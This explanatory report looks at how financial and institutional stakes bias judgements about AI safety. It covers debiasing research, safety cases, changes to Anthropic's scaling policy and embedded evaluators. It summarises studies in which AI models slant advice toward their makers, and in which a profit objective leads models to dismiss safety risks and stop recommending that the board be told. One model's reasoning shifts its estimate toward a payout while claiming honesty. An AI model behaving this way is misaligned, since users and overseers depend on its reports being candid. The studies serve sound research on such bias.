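A critic who suspects bias should say how they think it affected the claim. "She works for an AI company" could mean that an engineer is lying, that she avoided a test because she feared the result, or that she was already an optimist when she applied for the job. If she avoided a test, her records should lack one that a careful engineer would have run. Without a prediction like this, which her records could contradict, the accusation gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

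The critic should then make the same accusation against someone on his own side. If he dismisses a company scientist's claim because of her salary, he should ask how much he would discount the claim of a campaigner who would lose her job if the risk turned out to be small. The two discounts need not be equal, because a fortune in shares may distort judgement more than an ordinary salary does. But he should be able to justify any difference, since people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves.

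Even a fair accusation can make a discussion worse. Aikin describes an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, some seeing it with hostile comments attached. The comments made readers' existing opinions more extreme. A critic who can get the evidence without attacking anyone's motives should usually do so.

These distinctions apply to reports in late 2026 that AI might soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption. The companies had an interest in making their models sound powerful. America's National Security Agency (NSA) also called recent AI developments "a significant threat". The NSA does not sell AI models, so its warning adds more evidence than another AI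 company's would, though less if it relied on what the companies had told it. If the companies let independent cryptographers try the code-breaking method on a test system, they can find out whether it works without trusting the companies or the NSA.

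## Which checks can people run on their own reasoning, and do they work?

A frontier AI company has promised to run ten tests for sabotage before it releases its next model. In January, a safety researcher there writes a note saying she will resign if the company releases the model before finishing them. She puts the note away until December. In October the company releases the model after six tests. It runs the other four in November and finds nothing wrong.

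When she reads the note in December, a large block of her shares will vest in three months, and she likes her team. It occurs to her that the company did run all ten tests, that the last four were the least important, and that in January she did not understand how releases work. All of this may be true, but someone who wanted to stay would also think it. She needs a way to tell whether she has learned something since January or has only found reasons to keep her job.

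### Why looking inward fails

She could start by asking herself whether the shares have influenced her. She would probably find no sign that they had, but she would learn little from that. Pronin (2007) explains that people rely heavily on introspection to judge their own bias, although bias tends to work unconsciously.

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) told 24 Stanford students about eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. The gap was smaller when another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates (5.05 and 5.85). Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other people flying that day.

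The students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or unrealistic deadlines. Pronin and colleagues suggested that people notice these faults in themselves, at least afterwards. The researcher will notice if she misses a deadline, but no similar event will alert her if she misreads her note.

Learning about a bias does not seem to cure it. In a follow-up experiment, Pronin and colleagues took people who had rated themselves better than average and explained to them how a bias could have affected those ratings. The participants still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

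Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases either. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that people with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as other people's. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the actual biases. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues say most cognitive biases are *less* common among people with higher ability, although some readers took the blind-spot findings to mean that clever people are more biased. Myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when handling evidence, seems to be an exception because, according to Stanovich (2013), it has very little relation to intelligence.

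The surveys may exaggerate the blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but suspected that the questions partly create it. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias before rating how much the average person shows it, so they have a strong hint about others but none about themselves. In the first experiment, people's ratings of themselves varied more than their ratings of others, as this explanation predicts. Even if the blind spot is smaller than the surveys suggest, a researcher still can't detect an unconscious influence by looking for it, so she needs a procedure that works even when she feels objective.

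### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave students with strong opinions on the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students who received no special instructions rated the study they agreed with as more convincing, and their opinions became more extreme. Telling others to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. A third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this removed both effects.

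The result fits Kunda's point that wanting to be accurate helps only if people have a better method. Students told to be unbiased probably thought they already were, while the other instruction gave students something specific to do.

The researcher can ask what she would think if the November tests had found sabotage. If she would have called the October release reckless, she can't now say that the timing of the tests didn't matter. The company did not know the results when it released the model, so they don't change how reckless or reasonable its decision was.

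Considering the opposite made the students treat the two studies more equally. Equal treatment is not always more accurate, because a surprising study can deserve closer scrutiny. The method is most useful when the result should not affect the judgement, as with the company's decision to release.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested another method on people negotiating over the motorcycle accident. The participants already knew which side they were on and had read the testimony. Before negotiating, some read about self-serving bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award moved closer together, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

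Two similar exercises from the same research programme did not work. Participants who only read about the bias expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. Writing an essay arguing the other side's case did not help participants settle either. Someone can write such an essay as a debating exercise without admitting any flaw in their own case.

The listing exercise may work less well outside the laboratory. The experiment was small, and Hippel and Hoeppner's repeat of the lawsuit experiment suggests that the bias is weaker than it first appeared, which would leave less for the exercise to correct. The negotiators had also held their positions for less than an hour, whereas the researcher has worked at her company for years.

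Her list might include the facts that nobody called the last four tests unimportant until the company was behind schedule and that she has not asked the people who designed the tests. She can check both before she decides.

### Judging the evidence before learning one's stake

In the commission experiments, advisers gave less self-serving advice when they compared the investments before learning which one paid them. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) used experiments with over 9,000 participants to test whether people would choose to protect themselves in this way.

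Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A was an urn of five balls, three worth $2 and two worth nothing, so a random draw was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to contain four $2 balls or two. The adviser saw one ball drawn from B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

If the ball was worth nothing, then by Bayes' rule there was a 75 per cent chance that B was the poor version, and a draw from B was worth $1.00 on average. An adviser with a 15-cent commission on B then had to choose between earning it and recommending the better product to her client.

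Saccardo and Serra-Garcia first assigned the order of information at random:

| Advisers who recommended the product that paid them | Saw the commission first | Judged quality first |
|---|---|---|
| When it was worse for the client | 79% | 62% |
| When it was better for the client | 89% | 86% |

Advisers who judged product quality before learning their commission were 17 percentage points less likely to give self-serving advice than those who saw the commission first, but most still recommended the worse product. Advisers who saw both at once gave self-serving advice about as often as those who saw the commission first, so the check helped only when advisers assessed the product before they knew what they stood to gain.

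In the main experiment, advisers chose whether to judge quality first or see their commission first. When the choice was free, 55 per cent of a general online sample wanted to see the commission first, as did 45 per cent of people who said they worked in finance or law. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then charged 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one of the options. When the charge was for judging quality first, 30 per cent still chose it, paying to limit their own bias. A larger share, 41 per cent, paid for the extra room to be biased that came with seeing the commission first when that option carried the charge.

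Advisers who chose to see the commission before judging quality also made more selfish choices in a separate task, though some may have looked first out of curiosity or to plan their answer. Of those who chose to judge quality first, 41 per cent of the general sample and 53 per cent of the professionals said they did so to limit bias.

Wanting to judge quality first did little for advisers who had to see the commission first. The experimenters gave most advisers the order they had chosen, but randomly gave some the opposite order. Among advisers who wanted to judge quality first, those who did so were 9 percentage points less likely to recommend the worse product for money than those who saw the commission first. Advisers who wanted to see the commission first gave more self-serving advice when they were allowed to. The information biased them even though they had deliberately sought it out.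 Some philosophers had argued that people would find it hard to deceive themselves deliberately.

The commissions were tiny, but raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order. All the experiments took place online, and each adviser made the main recommendation only once. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) have registered a laboratory replication with at least 300 people, who will play many rounds and learn the outcome of each. The replication could show whether experience reduces the bias. They expect the sample to be too small to test reliably how people's choices of order affect their advice.

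The researcher can't forget her shares before she reads the note. The closest alternative is to set the standard earlier, which the note only partly achieves because she already owned shares when she wrote it in January. But she didn't yet know how much they would be worth in December or which tests the company would postpone. Having the standard in writing also prevents her from misremembering it, as people in the memory experiment misremembered their test answers.

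She could also ask a friend outside the company to compare the note with an account of the release that doesn't name the company, before she tells him which answer she hopes for. But if she writes the account, she can leave things out, so he should also see the company's original promise and the dates of the tests.

The note can still be wrong. If she has learned since January that four of the tests could not detect sabotage, she should not resign just to be consistent. But she should be able to say what she learned, when she learned it and where someone else could check it.

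### Thought experiments

In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the writer Julia Galef recommends several thought experiments for noticing one's own motivated reasoning. Applied to the December decision, they might go like this:

| Test | Question for the researcher |
|---|---|
| Double standard | Would I accept this explanation from a rival that released a model after six of ten tests? |
| Outsider | If I had joined the company today, what would I make of the note and the release? |
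| Conformity | If all my colleagues thought the company had broken its promise, would I still defend it? |
| Selective sceptic | If the evidence that reassures me had pointed towards leaving, would I find it as convincing? |
| Status quo | If I had left in January, would I apply for this job now? |

The selective sceptic test has the most support, because it closely resembles the instruction that worked on the students reading about the death penalty. The other tests have little direct evidence. They also rely on the researcher to predict her own reactions honestly, and she can tell herself that she would excuse a rival too. She could reduce this problem by writing down her opinion of a rival's release when it happens, before her own company does something similar.

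Another method is the premortem, in which a person imagines that a plan has already failed and explains why. The researcher could imagine that it is December next year and staying was clearly a mistake, then explain what went wrong. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, found that people gave longer explanations of an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate. To avoid biasing herself toward resigning, she should also imagine that she resigned and regretted it.

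### Making it easier to leave

If resigning would ruin the researcher, she has a strong motive to conclude that the company kept its promise. She could therefore plan a tolerable exit before she asks whether to leave, by working out who else would hire her, how long her savings would last and what she would tell her family. If she knows she would be all right, she should find it less frightening to ask whether the company broke its promise. This follows from Bénabou's model, in which people with a way out have less reason to deny bad news, but no experiment has tested it on people deciding whether to resign.

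An attractive exit can also bias her. If a rival company has offered her twice her salary, she has a motive to decide that the release was unforgivable. Her exit should be acceptable to her but not so appealing that she looks forward to it.

She can also limit how much she depends on the company. With $60,000 in savings and expenses of $10,000 a month, she could manage for six months without pay. If she cut her expenses to $6,000 a month, she could manage for ten. She could avoid a mortgage that only her current salary would cover, and sell shares when the rules allow. But she can't sell unvested shares, and savings don't reduce her attachment to her colleagues.

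One of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments suggests that a small reduction in a person's stake might achieve little. Advisers could pay 5 cents to see their commission first. When the commission was 30 cents, 44 per cent paid, compared with 41 per cent at 15 cents and 13 per cent at 1 cent. However, at 1 cent the charge exceeded the commission, which could explain much of the drop. These percentages also show only how many advisers wanted to see the commission first, not how biased their advice was.

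### Scoring written forecasts

The researcher can test some of her judgements against events. She writes down the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and later calculates:

cost = (forecast − outcome)²

In the Brier score, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
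| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, her penalty is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If she had given it 30 per cent, the penalty would be 0.49. Over many forecasts, she does best by stating what she believes. For example, if an event has a 30 per cent chance, a forecast of 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09), while a forecast of 10 per cent has an average penalty of 0.25.

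A good score may not be much of an incentive. In the debating study, a prize ten times as large did not make debaters' factual beliefs any less biased. Forecasts probably help more by showing people errors they would otherwise forget or explain away.

Scoring forecasts works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10 per cent a year, and the researcher says 1 per cent while a colleague says 10. The researcher gets the better score in every year without a disaster. There is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of ten such years in a row, and her record would then wrongly suggest that she was the better forecaster.

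She can get feedback sooner by forecasting nearer events. For example, she might estimate the chance that an AI agent will escape from a test environment by June, that the company will shorten a planned test, or that a safety result will delay a release. In January she could have written down the chance that the company would finish all ten tests before releasing the model. If she had put it at 95 per cent, her penalty after the October release would have been 0.90.

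A single bad score could be bad luck, so she needs several forecasts. Suppose she gives each of 20 unwelcome events a 10 per cent chance, and six of them happen when she expected two. If her forecasts were right and the events were independent, the chance of six or more would be only about 1 per cent. But events at the same company are often linked, since one late project can shorten several tests, and that would make the result weaker evidence against her forecasts.

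An employee who forecasts bad news at her own company can check for bias by making the same kinds of forecast about a rival. If she underestimates bad news equally often at both companies, she is probably too optimistic in general. If she underestimates it only at her own, her loyalty or her shares are a more likely cause, though she may also have more misleading information about her own company.

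Good forecasts about nearer events do not prove that someone is right about the disaster she fears. She could predict every delayed test and still be wrong about whether the model would sabotage anything, just as a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. The most useful events to forecast are those that would probably have to happen before the disaster.

### Asking an AI model for a second opinion

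The researcher might paste her note and the record of the release into an AI model and ask for a neutral opinion. The model has no financial or social stake in the answer, as she does. But the company that made it has an interest in some of its answers, and several studies from 2026 found that models' answers favoured their makers.

A test in Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), *Value Leakage*, resembles her situation. A user has an interesting job and a better-paid but less interesting offer from another company, and asks for research on how much an interesting job matters. Anthropic's Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Most of the models tested never mentioned a possible bias. An Anthropic employee who asked Claude whether to resign might therefore get a slanted summary of the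 research that contains no false statements.

In another test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. Claude's answers or reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. Many of the biases were also small.

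A model's description of its own reasoning can be as unreliable as a person's. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and told it that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. In one run, the summary of its reasoning contained estimates of 54, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated statements that the figure was honest. The engineer does much the same thing when she repeats her shutdown test until a batch comes out well.

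In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. For the other four companies, the newest models showed the least favouritism. Those models may be fairer, or better at recognising a test.

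A goal set by an employer can also bias a model's judgement. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight models review ambiguous safety documents for a fictional manufacturer. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a company expert gave a reassuring explanation. Some models were also told that their main objective was to maximise the company's profitability. As a result, the share of judgements that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. Three models were almost unaffected. In a related experiment, an instruction to pursue safety caused no such shift.

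If the researcher uses her employer's internal assistant, she may not be able to see its instructions. If confidentiality rules allow, she could instead use an outside model and remove the company's name. That would make favouritism towards the company less likely, but she would still have to decide which facts to include.

Removing names does not remove every bias. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical medical data and described the exposure as either alcohol or a COVID-19 vaccine. Three of the four consistently concluded that alcohol caused cancer, but did not do so for the vaccine. It can be reasonable to start with different assumptions about alcohol and vaccines, and Yang found only suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. More precise instructions about the analysis reduced one model's gap between the two versions from 88 to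 54 percentage points. The researcher might therefore get a more consistent answer if she asks whether the release met the exact condition in her note, rather than whether the company behaved responsibly.

She can also bias the result herself by asking until she gets the answer she wants. Suppose each of four models independently has a 30 per cent chance of advising her to stay. If she asks them in turn until one does, she has a 76 per cent chance of getting that advice (1 − 0.7⁴). She should decide in advance which models to ask and what to ask them, and keep all the answers. She could also run the comparison that Betley and colleagues used, asking the same question with a rival's name in place of her employer's to see whether the answer changes.

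Asking a model for the weaknesses in her case for staying may be safer than asking it for a verdict. None of these studies tested whether this improves people's decisions, but it resembles the exercise that helped the negotiators, and she can check each point without trusting the model. For instance, if one of the weaknesses listed is that the company may have set the October release date before the first of the ten tests began, she can look that up, whichever company made the model.

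## What can organisations and outsiders do when self-checks fail?

Checks on one's own reasoning help only people who want to use them, and in the commission experiments many advisers paid to avoid one. The safety researcher can leave her January note in the drawer. An organisation can require everyone who works there to use a check, and outsiders can impose checks on the organisation itself. Suppose her company forms a committee to decide whether its next model is safe to release, and every member owns shares in the company.

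### Announcing the conflict

The committee could start by disclosing its members' shareholdings. Disclosure leaves their incentives unchanged and relies on other people to discount what they say. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment, in which 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when the guesses were too high. In one version, estimators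 saw a notice that their adviser wanted a high guess.

| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
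| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The estimators' errors grew significantly, though the fall in their earnings just missed statistical significance. The average guess was close to the truth with disclosure only because people tended to undervalue the jars. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

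Advisers could also earn up to $2 for an accurate private estimate, and disclosure hardly changed those estimates. Disclosure therefore seems to have changed what advisers said more than what they believed. A committee member who sincerely underestimates a risk may not exaggerate on purpose, but disclosing that she owns shares won't correct her belief.

In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the prices of houses that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, and discounting tended to make them more accurate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, still concluded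 that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the side effects of disclosure in some other experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, which would make it least useful against self-deception. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition gives less protection against a dangerous AI model, because people who distrust its developer cannot avoid the risk by choosing another one.

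### Removing the stake

The company could instead remove the incentive. American law bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, so officials often sell their holdings or step aside. If everyone who understands the new model owns shares, having them step aside would leave the decision to people who know less about it.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what they are. This works only once the trustee has replaced the original holdings, because an employee who hands over shares that the trustee can't yet sell still knows what she owns. The company could instead swap committee members' shares for a fixed sum and make sure their pay doesn't depend on the release date. Members would then give up any future rise in the share price, which at Anthropic was worth millions of dollars to some staff in 2026. Fewer people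 would want the job, though those who did might be more suitable.

Wall Street tried something similar in 2002 and 2003, when new rules separated stock analysts' pay from their banks' other business. Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. According to Cain's dissertation, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. Eleven of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that, after the rules took effect, analysts with ties to a company were no more likely than others to recommend its shares, though they were still reluctant to criticise it. Recommendations in general also became less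 informative.

Some AI companies have given people with less at stake some power over decisions, such as the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they secured a requirement that its directors consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Such a requirement can stop a director from openly trading safety for profit, but a director with a stake may still sincerely misjudge the danger, and even one without a stake depends on information from staff who own shares.

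### Having to explain a judgement

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their judgements to someone else. Expecting this made people think more self-critically mainly when they learned they would have to do it before they formed an opinion, and when they did not know what their audience thought. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular outcome. People who knew the audience's opinion tended to move towards it, and those who had already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it.

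Accountability is unlikely to improve judgement at a typical launch meeting, because the team has worked on the model for months and knows that the chief executive wants to release it. Similarly, the managers at Morton Thiokol had to justify their advice on Challenger to a customer who plainly wanted to launch. The company would do better to tell the launch committee at the start that outside specialists, whose opinions the members don't know, will question how they reached their decision. Even then, accountability helps only with errors that come from too little thought, and Lerner and Tetlock found that it made some other errors worse, such as giving weight to irrelevant details.

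### Hiding the answer until the analysis is finished

The engineer stopped checking her shutdown test when she found an explanation she liked. Blind analysis prevents this by having a computer alter the data or their labels, so that researchers don't see the real result until they have looked for errors and chosen their methods. In *Blind Analysis* (2015), MacCoun and Perlmutter recommended that other fields adopt the practice from physics.

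In the engineer's case, a program could add the same secret amount, positive or negative, to all 40 shutdown times. She could still compare the readings with the calibration log and write a rule for excluding faulty ones, but she wouldn't know how many shutdowns had taken over two seconds. Once she had committed to the rule, the program would remove the secret amount and she would report the result. To test a new AI model for sabotage, reviewers could score transcripts from it and an older model without knowing which was which.

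Particle physicists have long used blind analysis, but the case for it depends more on its logic than on experiments measuring how much bias it removes. It also can't help with tests nobody runs, so the engineer could analyse her readings blind and still never test the relay in the cold.

Opponents can fill such gaps by designing a test together. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. In 1988 they published joint experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced much of their disagreement to differences in procedure, including how each had presented the goals to participants. The engineer and a critic could agree on the temperature, the number of trials and how many slow shutdowns would count as a failure. But they need a question that a test can answer soon. Discussion alone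 barely changed anyone's views in the forecasting tournament on existential risk.

### Assigning people to attack the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes writing one as an example of motivated reasoning, because developers may be trying to show that their system is safe rather than find out whether it is. For instance, they might test a model's hacking skills on tasks unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability, then conclude that the model lacks it.

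Small distortions can add up in a long argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, developers needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If an honest figure for each part would be two percentage points lower, at 97.3 per cent, confidence in the conclusion should be only about 83 per cent. The chance that the argument fails would then be about 17 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

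Barrett and colleagues propose that other people attack the argument in stages:

1. The company picks a team with varied expertise to write the safety case.
2. The team looks for weaknesses in its own argument, for example with a premortem.
3. Specialists elsewhere in the company, who did not help to write it, look for more.
4. Outsiders, such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

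The team revises the case after each round of criticism and records any doubts it can't resolve. A challenger might ask, for example, whether executives would take a profitable model offline within a day, as the safety case assumes. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the people who challenged that safety case said the reviewers succeeded partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

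Developers and the people who challenge their safety case have been compared to defence and prosecution lawyers, whose opposite biases cancel out or at least largely correct each other. But nothing makes the biases equal. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent, the developers say 4 and the challengers say 16, so the average is right. If the challengers have only a week and see only the tests that the developers chose, they might say 7, and the average falls to 5.5. Both sides may also trust the same flawed test. Courts have rules about sharing evidence and a judge who gains nothing from the verdict, whereas the executives who hear both sides of a safety case may own shares. The executives may also let the developers answer a criticism by rewording a claim without changing the system, much as NASA redefined what counted as a failed turbine blade.

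### A promise that the company can rewrite

A company can also publish a standard in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient one later. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level, and committed the company to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

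Anthropic has since changed several of its commitments. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promise had been removed. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that its current policy set thresholds for ASL-4. It had not published the detailed warning tests it originally promised. The main list of changes on its website did not mention the removal of the promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

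Other revisions made the policy more specific. In spring 2025, Anthropic named AI abilities that would trigger extra security, such as fully automating the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports instead. The news site Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses", and critics saw a company abandoning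 a promise as it became hard to keep.

Both readings fit the change, but dated records could help tell them apart. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so competition alone was not a new reason. It might have since learned that other companies and governments were not going to adopt similar rules, and documents from 2023 could show whether the pledge had depended on them doing so. The October 2024 version already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, which suggests Anthropic did not invent the argument in 2026. If drafts show staff began rewriting the pledge only after a model was about to trigger a pause, rationalisation becomes more likely.

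A critic should also count how many changes tightened the policy and how many loosened it. If honest learning were equally likely to do either, five independent changes would all loosen it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). The real odds may not be equal, since a first draft can be too strict.

The policy faced a new test in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company seemed to have crossed the RSP's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised stronger safeguards and a report on where the company stood against the policy. If Anthropic now changes the threshold, it will need a reason that it could have given before METR's finding.

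### Letting evaluators inside

A company's own staff usually decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and they can be wrong for any of the reasons in this report. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators could observe models during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

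The companies were slower to give up control over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR ten days later, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table lists some of the terms, taken from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

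| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and roughly the access of internal risk teams, but no customer data or model architecture | No company veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
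| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and safety tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of its promise, since they are short pilots, evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. But he also welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilots will lead to more.

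METR's November report, based on a separate 11-week investigation, illustrates what outsiders can add. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated from benchmark scores that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures measure different things, because faster individuals don't speed up every part of a project equally, but someone who had only the staff's ratings could easily have expected far more progress. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so they probably didn't just find what they were looking for.

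Other people can't fully check the report, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That could be a good safety reason for the redactions, but they also protect Anthropic's lead, so his explanation would be more convincing if someone outside the company had approved them.

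Making evaluators independent also can't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about how a model will behave outside the test.

### Who pays the evaluator?

Financial auditors already have the conflict of interest that AI evaluators now face. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, according to Cain's dissertation, and often sold both services to the same client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose accounts that overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. New rules then separated auditing from much consulting, but companies still pay their own auditors. The experiments on auditors suggested that a conflict of interest can distort auditors' judgement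 without their knowing.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, has a similar conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

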